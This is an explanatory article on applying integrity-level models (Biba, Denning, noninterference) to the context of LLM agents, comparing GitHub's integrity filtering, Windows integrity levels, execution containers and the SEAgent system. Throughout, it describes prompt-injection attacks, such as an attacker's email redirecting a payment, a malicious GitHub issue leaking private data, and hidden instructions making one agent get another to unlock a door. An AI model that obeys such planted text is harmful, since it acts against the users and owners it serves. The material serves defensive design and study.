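# Integrity levels for language model context: can an agent obey "no read down"?

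## What are integrity levels, and what does an agent's context contain?

An integrity level is a rank that a computer system assigns to a program or a piece of data to record how far it trusts that item not to corrupt others. Operating systems use these ranks to keep, for example, a downloaded program from altering system files. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things such as search an inbox, send a message or move money. Its context is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output, and some of that text may come from strangers. Integrity levels might also be used to limit which parts of a context can affect what the agent does.

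The best-known rules come from Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written at MITRE for the US Air Force. In Biba's sense, a system has integrity if people can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not that code is a good one. Someone outside the system must first establish that a program works properly, and the levels then protect it against malicious change. They do little against honest mistakes. A program with enough privilege will sometimes make a wrong change by accident, and no level will stop it, which Biba illustrates in a footnote with the monkey that eventually types *Hamlet*.

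### Subjects, objects and levels

Biba divided a computer system into subjects, the active parts that process information (in practice, running programs), and objects, the passive parts that hold it, such as files. Each subject s has an integrity level i(s), and each object o has a level i(o). An object's level reflects how much damage someone could cause by sabotaging it. A subject's level depends on how trustworthy its user is, and should be no higher than the task requires.

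Secrecy levels keep information from leaking downwards. A program may not read data more secret than its own clearance, or write to data less secret. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) gave these levels a mathematical basis. Integrity levels reverse both rules to keep corruption from spreading upwards, so a program may not read data of lower integrity than its own, or write to data of higher integrity.

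Data needs an integrity level separate from its secrecy level. Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes, which many harmless programs need to read and emergency logistics programs depend on. Almost everyone should be able to read it, but almost no one should be able to change it. A low secrecy level allows the wide readership but does not protect against tampering.

Subjects can read objects, write to them, and invoke other subjects. By Biba's definition, a subject reads information when what it finds can affect the state it ends up in. Running a program also counts as reading, because the subject gets its instructions from an object.

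### Two prohibitions and three policies

Two inequalities carry most of the model:

- No read down: s may read o only if i(s) ≤ i(o).
- No write up: s may write to o only if i(o) ≤ i(s).

Similarly, a subject may invoke only subjects at or below its own level, because otherwise an untrusted program could get a trusted one to cause damage on its behalf.

*FreeBSD Mandatory Access Control Usage for Implementing Enterprise Security Policies* (Bolshakov and Reshetova, 2007) applies these rules to a small imaginary company, using the integrity module of the FreeBSD operating system. John, the chief executive, works at level 10, and Mary in sales works at level 2. Mary cannot alter John's documents, and John cannot open Mary's level 2 report, which keeps unchecked figures out of his decisions. The company still needs sales figures, so a manager, Jane, may lower her own level to 2, read the report,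 check it and relabel it as level 10. Security researchers call raising a label deliberately and with authorisation "endorsement", and such checks are central to the Clark–Wilson model.

No write up appears in all three of Biba's mandatory policies. They differ in what they do about reading.

| Policy | What may a program read? | What happens to its level? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | Only data at or above its own level | It stays fixed |
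| Fixed-level rule (Biba's "ring policy") | Anything | It stays fixed |
| Low-water-mark rule | Anything | It falls to the lowest level the program has read |

Under the low-water-mark rule the system updates the program's level after every read:

i(s) = min(i(s), i(o))

where the i(s) on the right is the level just before the read. A program at level 5 that reads a file at level 2 is from then on a level 2 program, and reading a level 5 file afterwards does not bring it back up.

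Restrictions on reading can stop information from rising to a higher integrity level as programs pass it along. Suppose program s₁ reads object o₁ and writes to o₂, then s₂ reads o₂ and writes to o₃, and so on. Under the strict rule, each write requires i(oₖ₊₁) ≤ i(sₖ) and each read requires i(sₖ) ≤ i(oₖ). Together these give i(oₖ₊₁) ≤ i(oₖ) at every step, so information never reaches an object of a higher level than the one it started in. The low-water-mark rule gives the same guarantee, because reading lowers the program to the level of what it has read. The fixed-level rule keeps only the write inequality, so a level 5 program may read a level 0 file and copy it into a level 5 file. Biba knowingly accepted this gap. The fixed-level rule prevents direct sabotage and leaves the program to check whatever it reads.

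A Purdue University lecture compares the policies by how much trust in programs each requires. The fixed-level rule assumes that a program can read bad input, handle it correctly and still produce output worthy of the program's level. The strict and low-water-mark rules assume that bad input may contaminate the program. Which policy suits an agent depends largely on which assumption is true of a language model.

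Biba recommended the strict rule for the Air Force's system because it gave the most protection practical and was simple enough to understand and certify. For places that found it too cumbersome, Biba suggested the fixed-level rule, which is close to how Windows uses integrity levels. Under the low-water-mark rule, a program that read one low-integrity file could lose the right to write to the files it needed. The MITRE report calls this "rather disagreeable behavior," and later writers call it self-revocation.

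### What level does a mixture have?

Biba's rules compare one program with one object, but an agent's output may draw on dozens of texts at once, so we also need a rule for combinations of inputs. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) provides one. Its model has a set of classes, a relation that defines whether information may flow from one class to another, and an operator that gives the class of any result computed from two inputs. The result's class depends only on the classes of the inputs, so the sum of two numbers gets the same class as a comparison of them.

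Under a few assumptions, these parts form a lattice, a set of levels in which any two have a defined combination. Denning argued that consistency requires these assumptions. If a program may copy a into b, and then b into c, a ban on copying a directly into c would achieve nothing. Likewise, a system that forbids copying a into c must also forbid storing a + b in c, since a programmer could set b to zero and copy a. The combining operator also gives the same result in any order, so it extends from two inputs to any number.

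In work on secrecy, combining information moves it up the lattice, to a class at least as secret as each input, which Denning calls the "join". Biba's ordering permits flow from high integrity to low, so combining information moves it down. Sandhu (1993) showed in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* that the two differ only in naming, because turning one lattice upside down makes the two sets of rules the same. From here on, levels are numbers, a higher number means more trust, and a combination takes the lowest level among its inputs. For example, text derived from sources at levels 3, 2 and 0 has level 0. Some papers call this same operation a join.

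Denning also noticed that information can flow without anyone copying it. If b starts out nonzero and a program runs the instruction "if a = 0, set b to 0", anyone who then looks at b learns whether a was zero, even if the assignment never ran. Denning called this an implicit flow, as opposed to the explicit flow of a copy. An email that determines whether an agent sends a payment, but contributes no text to the payment, influences it through an implicit flow.

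### Noninterference

The strongest property one could want from integrity levels is noninterference, which means that low-integrity input has no effect on high-integrity output. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defined it for users of a shared machine. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if the second group would see the same output when the machine is rerun with all of the first group's commands deleted.

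Li, Mao and Zdancewic, in *Information Integrity Policies*, state the version for integrity. Let a program f take a tainted (low-integrity) input a and an untainted input b, and produce a tainted output c and an untainted output d. The program is noninterfering if, for every a and a′,

f(a, b) = (c, d) implies f(a′, b) = (c′, d).

One may swap the tainted input for anything whatever. The tainted output may change from c to c′, but d stays as it was.

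Unlike Biba's rules, which govern individual reads and writes, noninterference concerns the effect of the whole program and covers implicit flows as well as explicit ones. Li and colleagues point out that it is usually too restrictive in practice, because a program that reads from the internet could never let what it read affect any untainted data.

### How an agent's context grows

An agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model takes a sequence of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) and produces more tokens. The program starts the sequence with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), adds the user's message, and passes the sequence to the model. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the call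 and its result to the sequence, and passes the sequence to the model again. This repeats until the model gives an answer or the program stops it.

An agent's context contains text from very different sources in one sequence. Special markers show where the user's message begins and where a tool result ends, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are themselves tokens, and the model learns how to respond to them in training. Nothing in how the model works forces it to treat the text inside a tool result only as data.

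This is why prompt injection works. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions contained in text from an untrusted source. The attacker may not need access to the agent, only a way to place text where the agent will read it, such as a web page, a support ticket or an email. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the attack with older failures in which data and commands shared one channel. The most similar is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem by defining the structure of the query before inserting the user's text, so that the database could no longer parse the text as a command. This solution depends on SQL having a grammar that separates commands from values. English has no such grammar,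 so a sentence in an email can be a fact, a request or an order depending on how the reader interprets it.

Training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model now about a year old, from tests where attackers planted instructions in material that a coding agent would read. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred. The rates for repeated attempts matter because an attacker who can send an agent one email can usually send many more.

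### The landlord's invoice

We can compare the different rules using one small task. A user asks an assistant to find the landlord's invoice in the inbox and pay it. The inbox contains the genuine invoice and an email in which an attacker asks for the payment to go to another account.

Let the system prompt have level 3, the user's message level 2 and any email level 0. Level 1 stays free for sources in between. By the time the assistant has searched the inbox, its context looks like this:

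| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The assistant's developer | 3 |
| Request to pay the invoice | The user | 2 |
| Tool call that searches the inbox | The model, from the two texts above | 2 |
| Email with the genuine invoice | The landlord | 0 |
| Email that names another account | The attacker | 0 |

The search call has level 2 because a combination takes the lowest level among its inputs, here 3 and 2.

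A payment is a consequential action, meaning a tool call with effects worth protecting, and it requires level 2. A gate, which is ordinary code outside the model, enforces this by checking labels and allowing or refusing each tool call. In Biba's terms, the bank account is an object at level 2, and the gate applies the "no write up" rule, so a subject at level 0 or 1 cannot make a payment.

The landlord's email and the attacker's both get level 0, because a level records how far the system trusts a source, and anyone can write to an inbox. The account number and the amount appear only in the landlord's email, so the assistant cannot make the payment from high-integrity text alone. This makes the payment a data-dependent task, meaning that nobody can know the correct tool call until the data has arrived. Noninterference would require the same payment whatever the emails contained, so an assistant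 that takes the account number from the inbox violates it even when there is no attacker. An attacker might also succeed with a convincing false invoice that contains no instructions.

### What is the subject?

Most of Biba's terms apply fairly easily to this scene. Emails, files, web pages and bank accounts are objects. A tool call that changes one of them is a write, and a request to another agent is an invocation. The subject is much less clear. Biba warned in the MITRE report that the choice of subjects and objects is often "policy dependent". On Multics, the mainframe system Biba was writing for, a user's whole process was the subject under one policy, and the separate procedures inside it were subjects under another.

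The model itself is a poor choice of subject, although people often speak of its integrity falling when it reads something bad. A model in use is a fixed set of numbers, and reading an email does not change them. The same model may serve thousands of users at once, so if its level fell for one user, it would have to fall for all of them.

A single model call is a better choice of subject. It begins with nothing, reads the whole context, produces one output and ends, so its level is the lowest label in the context. The subject could equally be the whole session, from the user's first message onwards, with a level that falls as lower-labelled material comes in. The two choices give the same level as long as the surrounding program only appends text, because each new call rereads everything the session has read. They can differ when the program removes text. If it deletes both emails before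 the next call, that call may start at level 2, while the session remains at 0.

Deleting the emails is only safe, though, if nothing derived from them stays in the context. The context includes the model's own earlier output, and a note the model wrote after reading the emails has level 0 by the combination rule, even though no outsider wrote any of it.

Sandhu distinguishes a user, who is a human being, from a subject, which is a program running on that user's behalf. One user can have several subjects running at different levels. For example, an army officer cleared for secret files can log in at a lower level to write a public notice. Similarly, an agent could make several model calls for one user, each with its own context and level.

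On Biba's definition, a model has read an email only once the text can alter what the model does next. When the assistant searches the inbox, the surrounding program fetches the emails and may then put them into the model's context. An email that the program stores in a variable and never adds to the context has not been read. Every token that does enter the context counts as read, even a legal footer that seems to have no effect on the output. Sandhu gives the general reason, which is that without knowing what a program does inside, one has to assume that anything it reads may flow into anything it writes. Biba also treats running a program as a form of reading. This fits language models especially well because they receive data and instructions by the same route, whereas a conventional program can load a file as data and never execute it.

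The choice of policy is also open. Narisetty and colleagues apply Biba to agents with a rule that a subject may not read below its level "without being lowered to that level". This wording combines two policies that Biba kept separate. The low-water-mark rule lets the assistant open the inbox but lowers its level to match, while the strict rule forbids it from opening the inbox at all.

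## What happens if an agent may never read below its own level?

Under the strict rule, an agent at level 2 may read only text at level 2 or above. Every token in the context counts as read, so the check has to happen before text enters the context. The program around the model compares each item's label with the agent's own level and removes any item below it. In the landlord example, every email has level 0, so the assistant's search of the inbox would return an empty list. The attacker's email could do no harm, but the assistant also couldn't pay the landlord.

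The rule is more useful where trusted people and strangers write in the same place and the system can tell them apart. GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, is such a place, and its integrity filtering applies the strict rule in a working product.

### GitHub's five levels

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents on chores that a project's maintainers describe in plain English, such as sorting bug reports or updating documentation. GitHub made the tool generally available in October 2026 (Rojas, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, 2026).

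On a public project, anyone can open an issue (a bug report or a request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that handle these submissions, points out that the agents must read them to do their work, while holding credentials that let them post comments and run commands. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes how researchers at Noma Security used an issue on a public project to make a workflow's agent publish private content.

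The filter gives each issue, pull request, comment and commit (a saved change to the code) one of five levels described in GitHub's reference documentation.

| Level | What starts at this level |
|---|---|
| Merged | Pull requests and commits that are now part of the project's main branch, whoever wrote them |
| Approved | Text by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from the project's own branches; recognised bots; everything in a private repository |
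| Unapproved | Text by past contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Everything else, including text by people with no connection to the project |
| Blocked | Text by users whom the maintainers have blocked |

*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, a design post by GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, puts merged code at the top level, even if a stranger wrote it. An owner's comment starts one level lower. Merged code ranks higher because a maintainer has accepted it and nobody can alter the commit afterwards.

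A text's level does not depend on its wording. GitHub Next argues that maintainers who screen for suspicious wording have to keep adapting, because attackers rephrase their instructions, split them across several fields or surround them with harmless text. Stricter screening also removes more legitimate text.

### How approval changes a level

The table gives an item's base level, which maintainers can override. Some of the overrides use the short tags that people attach to issues and pull requests, such as "bug". GitHub calls these tags "labels", but "tag" avoids confusion with integrity labels. The filter applies the first of these rules that fits:

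1. If the maintainers have blocked the author, the level is blocked.
2. If the item carries a refusal tag, the level is none.
3. If the maintainers have listed the author as trusted, or the item carries an approval tag, the level is max(base, approved), meaning the higher of the two.
4. Otherwise the level is the base level.

Suppose a stranger reports a bug. The report starts at the level "none". A maintainer reads it and adds the approval tag "human-reviewed", which raises it to "approved". If a colleague then adds the refusal tag "needs-security-review", the report drops back to "none", because the second rule comes before the third. The maintainers choose which tags have these effects.

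An approval tag is a form of endorsement, like Jane's relabelling of the sales report in the FreeBSD example. Maintainers can also enable a quicker form that uses emoji reactions. By default, a thumbs-up or a heart raises an item to approved, and a thumbs-down or a confused face lowers it to none. Only reactions from accounts at approved level or above count, and disapproval overrides endorsement. Neither tags nor reactions can raise an item to merged. Approval applies to the whole issue or comment, which its author may still be able to edit, so the text may change after a maintainer endorses it.

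### Defaults and the gateway

If the maintainers of a public repository set no threshold, GitHub sets it to approved. The agent then receives merged code, text from the project's own people, and anything a maintainer has endorsed. Private repositories have no filter by default, and setting the threshold to approved would change little because every item in them already starts at approved or higher. A private project therefore relies on choosing whom to admit, and a new contractor's comment has the same level as the owner's.

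The filter runs in a gateway, a separate program between the agent and GitHub's tools. When the agent requests a list of issues, the gateway fetches them and works out each one's level from facts such as the author's role. It removes the issues below the threshold and passes on the rest. It logs each removal for the maintainers, but the agent receives only the shorter list. The check is ordinary code outside the model, so no wording in an issue can make the model skip it.

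The gateway's code documentation on pkg.go.dev lists three ways to handle a read that breaks the rule. "Strict" mode blocks the read. "Filter" mode removes the offending items from a list, so the agent can still read the rest of a discussion that includes a stranger's comment. "Propagate" mode allows the read and lowers the agent's level, as the low-water-mark rule would. Integrity filtering uses filter mode, which applies Biba's strict rule to each item separately.

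Its coverage has gaps. Some workflows run setup steps that fetch GitHub content before the agent starts. A second filter covers these steps, but it applies only the threshold and the list of permitted repositories, not the lists of blocked and trusted users or the approval and refusal tags. A blocked user who has contributed before could therefore get text past this filter when the threshold is set to "unapproved", and a setup step might pass that text to the agent. Maintainers can also switch the second filter off. GitHub Next describes support for other sources, such as the project tracker Jira, as future work, so web pages and messages from other services need some other protection.

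### Workflows that need a lower threshold

GitHub recommends a threshold of approved or merged for workflows that change code. Triage, the sorting of new issues, cannot work well at that setting because it is meant to handle text from outsiders. GitHub suggests a threshold of unapproved for triage. Spam detection needs a threshold of none, since an agent cannot find spam in messages that the gateway has removed.

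In Biba's terms, lowering the threshold lowers the agent's own integrity level, so "no write up" should then reduce what it may change. GitHub lets maintainers do this through a separate mechanism called safe outputs. They list the actions a workflow may take, and the system refuses any other. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated repository maintenance, describes an agent called Repo Assist that triages issues by adding tags and comments. A malicious issue might get Repo Assist to add the wrong tag, but not to open a pull request, unless the maintainers have listed that action too. For spam detection, the guide advises against letting the agent change anything on GitHub directly.

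Maintainers have to match the filter's threshold to the agent's permissions themselves. If they set the threshold to none and also allow the agent to merge pull requests, the filter will not correct the mismatch. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) adds that the standard protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs.

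Even the lower threshold for triage excludes many people. GitHub's guide describes Repo Assist as receiving all incoming content, "so nothing is silently ignored", yet sets its threshold to unapproved. A user who reports a bug but has never contributed to the software would normally have no connection to the project, so the report would start at none and never reach the agent. Many projects have triage mainly to handle such reports.

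### Which tasks survive?

Some tasks need the agent to handle untrusted text without needing the model to read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an exact test for tasks of this kind. They define a task t by the user's request, the available tools and a set D of possible states of the data. Each d in D might be one inbox that the agent could find. The notation ⟦t⟧ d stands for all the sequences of actions that would solve the task if the data were d. The task is data independent if

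⋂ (⟦t⟧ d)|¬Query ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D.

The subscript ¬Query removes model calls from each sequence, leaving the tool calls and the final response. The intersection then contains only the sequences that solve the task for every possible d. If there is at least one, the agent can commit to it before any data arrives; otherwise, the task is data dependent.

One of their examples is a request to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone as a Slack message. Two calls are enough:

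- read_emails(number = 3)
- send_message(to = user, message = the result of the first call)

These calls are correct whatever the emails contain, so the task is data independent. The second call has to refer to the emails without copying their text, because the text differs from one inbox to the next.

The landlord's invoice fails the test because no single sequence of calls pays it correctly in every possible inbox. The landlord might ask for $900 in account A in one inbox and $950 in account B in another, and a payment that is right for the first is wrong for the second. Forwarding the whole email to the payment tool would not help, since the tool needs an account number and an amount. A second model call could extract those details, but Costa and colleagues count tasks that need this help separately, and the details would still come from level 0 text.

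In other tasks, the data determines whether the agent should act at all. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. No single plan suits both an inbox with a request and an inbox without one.

Under the strict rule, an agent can do a data-independent task only if the surrounding program stores the text and lets the agent pass it on by reference. GitHub's gateway removes filtered items, so an agent behind it could not forward a stranger's issue. The definition of data independence allows all the data to vary, but the strict rule hides only the data below the threshold, so some data-dependent tasks are still possible. For example, an agent that reviews merged code may read all the data its task depends on. This is why the filter suits code maintenance much better than it would suit an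 inbox.

Costa and colleagues measured what an agent loses under this rule on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in four simulated settings. They compared an agent that read everything with one that kept low-integrity text in variables and never read it. Both used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the figures below come from runs without attacks.

| Setting | Data-independent tasks | Completed without reading low-integrity text | Completed when reading everything |
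|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 47.5% | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 43.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 57.4% | 98.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 93.3% |

The restricted agent completed fewer tasks in every setting, by 37.8 percentage points on average. In three of the four settings, it still did better than the share of data-independent tasks would suggest. The labelling probably explains much of this better result. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted only if one of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it, so the agent could read the rest. In one banking task, the user asks for a new password if any recent transaction looks suspicious. An agent in their tests judged this from the amounts, which counted as trusted, and never read the untrusted subject lines.

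A better model might make fewer mistakes with the variables, but it could not recover facts that the rule prevents it from reading. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the strict rule does not allow if the file has low integrity.

### What removal achieves and what it costs

Text that never enters the context cannot influence the model, so the filter achieves noninterference for the wording of the text it removes. This holds for any model, even one that an attacker could easily mislead. When Costa and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks, they counted 152 real successes against the agent that read everything and none against the agent that kept low-integrity text in variables.

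Outsiders can still have some influence on an agent that never reads their text. A new issue can start a workflow, and enough new issues can use up a project's computing budget, so GitHub offers limits on how often a workflow runs. Filtering after a search could have a similar weakness. If a tool returned only the thirty newest issues and the gateway then removed those from strangers, a stranger who opened thirty issues could leave the agent with an empty list.

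The most obvious problem is that the agent loses information and may not realise that anything is missing. If a maintainer asks whether anyone else has reported a crash, the agent may answer no because the gateway removed all twelve reports. A discussion can also become hard to follow, for example when the gateway keeps a maintainer's "yes, let's do it that way" but removes the suggestion above it. GitHub lists filtered content as a common reason for workflows to fail. Maintainers can look up the removals in the log and then lower the threshold, trust the author or approve the item, but if they approve items one by one, they have to do some of the reading that the agent was supposed to save them.

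The filter also gives no protection against an attacker whose account meets the threshold. GitHub Next acknowledges that if someone takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will still label comments from that account approved. A threshold of unapproved is much easier to meet, since first-time contributors already do. An honest maintainer can also let an attack through by pasting a stranger's error message into a comment. The message gets the maintainer's level, because the filter does not divide a comment by who wrote each part.

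Finally, the filter does not catch unintentional errors. Costa and colleagues note that a model can misread a request even when all its data is trustworthy, and trusted text can also be wrong. An out-of-date installation guide on a project's main branch has the highest level GitHub can give, while a stranger's issue pointing out the error starts at "none". At the default threshold, an agent told to keep the documentation accurate would read the guide but never receive the correction.

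## What would Windows integrity levels do for an agent?

Unlike GitHub's filter, which protects an agent by withholding text, Windows by default lets a program read files of any integrity level and uses the levels only to limit what the program can change. Microsoft added this mechanism, called Mandatory Integrity Control, to Windows Vista in 2006, mainly to contain programs that handle material from the internet.

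### Levels, labels and the access check

Before integrity levels, Windows decided access mostly by user. Each file had a list of the people and groups who could read, change or run it. Any program a person started could do whatever that person could, so a game from an unknown website had the same access to someone's documents as their word processor. Integrity levels let Windows treat two programs differently even when the same person runs both.

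Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control* defines four main levels.

| Level | What normally runs at it |
|---|---|
| System | Windows' own background services |
| High | Programs running with full administrator rights |
| Medium | Almost everything else a user starts |
| Low | The few programs built to work with minimal rights |

Windows attaches an access token to every running program, which records the program's integrity level and identifies its user. An object's level is in its mandatory label. Microsoft's *Windows Integrity Mechanism Design* explains that Windows keeps this label separate from the permission list so that programs that edit permissions don't alter it. When a program tries to change a file, Windows compares the two levels before it checks the permission list. A low-integrity program therefore cannot change a medium-integrity file, even if the list gives its user full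 control.

Most files have no label, and Windows treats them as medium. This default protected people's existing documents from low programs without anyone having to label them. Windows labels everything a low program creates as low, because otherwise the program could not reopen its own temporary files to add to them. Programs at medium or above normally create files without a label, so even a high program's files usually count as medium.

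### Why Windows allows reading down

A label can carry up to three prohibitions, and all of them restrict programs below the object's level:

- No write up, which Windows applies by default.
- No read up, which Windows uses to protect the memory of running programs, since it may contain passwords.
- No execute up, which can stop lower programs from activating certain software components.

None of these rules is Biba's "no read down". The rule against reading up protects secrets but doesn't keep bad input away from a trusted program.

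Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?* compares the Windows design with Biba's and confirms that a program keeps its level after reading low-integrity data. This is close to Biba's fixed-level rule and has the same gap. When a medium program copies a low file, the copy has no label, so Windows treats it as medium.

The designers had practical reasons for stopping there. When a reader asked about "no read down" in the comments on Microsoft's *Mandatory integrity control in Windows Vista*, its author, Steve Riley, replied that Microsoft wanted to keep the mechanism simple and use it to control writes. He later added that under that rule, an ordinary medium-level user could never read anything the low-level browser had saved.

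Microsoft also rejected the low-water-mark rule, under which a program's integrity level falls when it reads a lower-integrity file. The program might have many high-integrity files open at that point. Forcing it to close them would disrupt its work. If it kept them open, other low-integrity programs could tamper with it and reach the files through it.

Instead, Microsoft assumed that a program handling untrusted data would either run at a low level or check the data before using it. Windows does not enforce this, and Microsoft acknowledges that many attacks take over a program by getting it to read a malformed file. For ordinary software, checking the data often means confirming that a file has the right format. That would not help an agent much, because a prompt injection can be a well-formed email.

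### The landlord's invoice at two levels

Suppose the assistant that pays the landlord runs on a Windows PC, and each email is a file with a low label. Windows may not actually label the emails this way. According to the design document, a file gets a low label only if a low program creates it, it inherits the label from its folder, or the program that creates it requests one. An ordinary mail program running at medium could therefore save the attacker's email as a medium file, although Riley gives the example of an email attachment that Windows saves at low integrity because it came from the internet.

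First, suppose the assistant runs at medium, which corresponds to level 2 in the original example. It reads the attacker's level 0 email and stays at level 2. The payment requires level 2, so the "no write up" rule allows it. If the assistant acts on the email, it sends the money to the attacker without breaking any Windows rule.

If the assistant runs at low integrity instead, it cannot alter the user's documents or install a program that starts with the computer, even if it tries to follow instructions in the email. But it can save a receipt only in the few folders labeled low. It also cannot operate the user's ordinary programs by clicking and typing, because Windows stops low programs from sending most commands to the windows of higher ones.

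Running the assistant at the low level protects the computer much better than it protects the user's money or privacy. The assistant can still read many of the user's files and use the network. Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista* notes that a low-level browser can log in to network services as the current user. The bank account is on the bank's servers and has no Windows label, so an assistant with a password or an open session for the bank can still pay the attacker. It could also email the attacker a copy of the user's tax return.

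### The browser and its broker

Microsoft faced a similar problem with Internet Explorer, which had to display pages from anywhere and also save files and change settings. Its solution, Protected Mode, split the browser into two programs. One ran at low integrity, fetched and displayed web pages, and contained all the browser's extensions. The other, called a broker, ran at medium integrity and handled the few operations that needed more access, such as saving a file to a place the user chose. The broker asked the user to confirm some of these operations. Microsoft designed the split assuming that an attacker had already taken over the low-integrity program.

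An agent could use the same arrangement. A low-integrity program would make the model's tool calls, and a medium-integrity broker would hold the bank password and act as the gate from the landlord example. This works only if the low-integrity program has no other way to reach the bank, which Windows integrity levels alone do not ensure.

The broker also relies on the fixed-level rule, since it reads requests from a less trusted program without losing its level. The rule suits the broker better than the model because a payment request has a few fixed fields, which ordinary code can check against a list of known payees or a spending limit. But if the landlord is a new payee, the account number alone doesn't show whether the landlord or the attacker supplied it.

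### Separate accounts for Windows agents

Microsoft's recent protections for agents on Windows rely mainly on separate accounts and containers. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) introduced them for Copilot Actions, an experimental assistant that clicks, types and scrolls in the user's programs. The assistant runs under its own standard account, and the user shares files with it as they would with a family member on the same PC. It works in an "agent workspace" with its own desktop and may ask the user to approve sensitive actions.

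A separate account fixes one weakness of the low-level assistant, since ordinary permission lists can stop the agent from reading private files. The user still has to share whatever the task needs. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes agent access to six common folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. The first previews gave agents read and write access to all six when an administrator turned the feature on. By December 2025, newer previews asked for consent and let users set access for each agent, but still only for all six folders together. An agent with access can read an attacker's file in Downloads and then overwrite the user's work in Documents.

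Microsoft went further with Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which run an agent, or just its tools and the code it writes, inside enforced limits. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes two initial kinds of container. Process isolation restricts which files and network addresses a piece of code can use, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent has adopted it. Session isolation gives longer-running work its own account and separates it from the user's desktop and clipboard. Microsoft also plans small virtual machines for riskier work, partly because language models are getting better at escaping from software containers. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reports that MXC became generally available in October 2026.

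An example in *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of the release, comes close to "no write up". A coding agent updating a website may change the site's code and read the live server's settings, but may not change those settings. The container blocks the change even if the model attempts it as the quickest way to finish the job. Microsoft's principle is that "An agent cannot be its own security authority", which is also the reason for putting a gate outside the model.

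These limits depend on which agent is running and what its developer or administrator has allowed. In Microsoft's examples, the limits do not tighten after the agent reads something from a stranger. In the case of the landlord's invoice, a container could block the bank's website. If it allowed the site, the agent could pay the attacker as easily as the landlord, unless the user noticed the wrong account number when approving the payment.

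### SEAgent

A system built for agents can make permission depend on what the agent has read. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents one called SEAgent. Like Windows, it enforces mandatory rules outside the program it controls, but it labels tools, agents and databases instead of files. Each gets an integrity label of either "trusted" or "unfiltered". Tools also have labels for what kind of thing they act on, whether they read, write or execute, how sensitive the action is, and how private their results are.

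SEAgent keeps a graph of where information has travelled while the agent handles a request. When the agent calls a tool, SEAgent adds an arrow from the agent to the tool, and when the result comes back, it adds one from the tool to the agent. Before each new tool call, SEAgent searches the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any path that starts at a tool returning unfiltered external text and ends at a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity.

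In the landlord example, the inbox tool would be external and unfiltered, and the payment tool would be highly sensitive. Once the assistant had searched the inbox, SEAgent would block the payment, even if the assistant had chosen the landlord's account, because the rule depends only on the path. Unlike the strict rule, SEAgent lets the assistant read the invoice and tell the user its contents.

Maintainers can set a rule to ask the user instead of blocking the call. The user can then refuse, allow the action once, or always allow that pattern. Always allowing it would be risky here, because the genuine invoice and the false one follow the same path from inbox to payment. SEAgent's rules can also check the tool's inputs, so a safer exception would allow payments only to an account number the user has already supplied.

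The graph also covers agents that work through other agents. Ji and colleagues describe a web-search agent from an untrusted developer, with hidden instructions to send a smart-lock agent a request to open the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent treats the request as trusted and carries it out. Biba's limits on invoking higher subjects were meant to prevent this kind of harm. SEAgent blocks the unlocking because the path began at an unfiltered agent.

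On AgentDojo, the test set that Costa and colleagues used, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. Ji and colleagues also tested attacks hidden in a database that the agent consulted. Between 49.7% and 80.0% of these succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the type of harm, and none succeeded against SEAgent. These results depend on correct labels. For the tests, a language model proposed the labels and people corrected them.

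SEAgent's effect on ordinary work is less clear. Ji and colleagues used AgentDojo only to measure protection, and measured usefulness mainly on API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with 52 tools. In a version that turned each conversation into a single request, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. API-Bank may contain few tasks like the landlord's invoice, where the agent has to act on a stranger's text. In a further test with several agents, they switched off the labels and rules, so the results do not show how often the rules interfere with ordinary work.

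Ji and colleagues suggest avoiding the two false alarms by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, so this would also let an attacker's edit influence a sensitive action. The difficulty arises partly because SEAgent gives everything from one tool the same integrity label, whereas GitHub's gateway can separate a maintainer's comment from a stranger's. Ji and colleagues accept this limitation because fixed labels keep the rules predictable and easy to audit.

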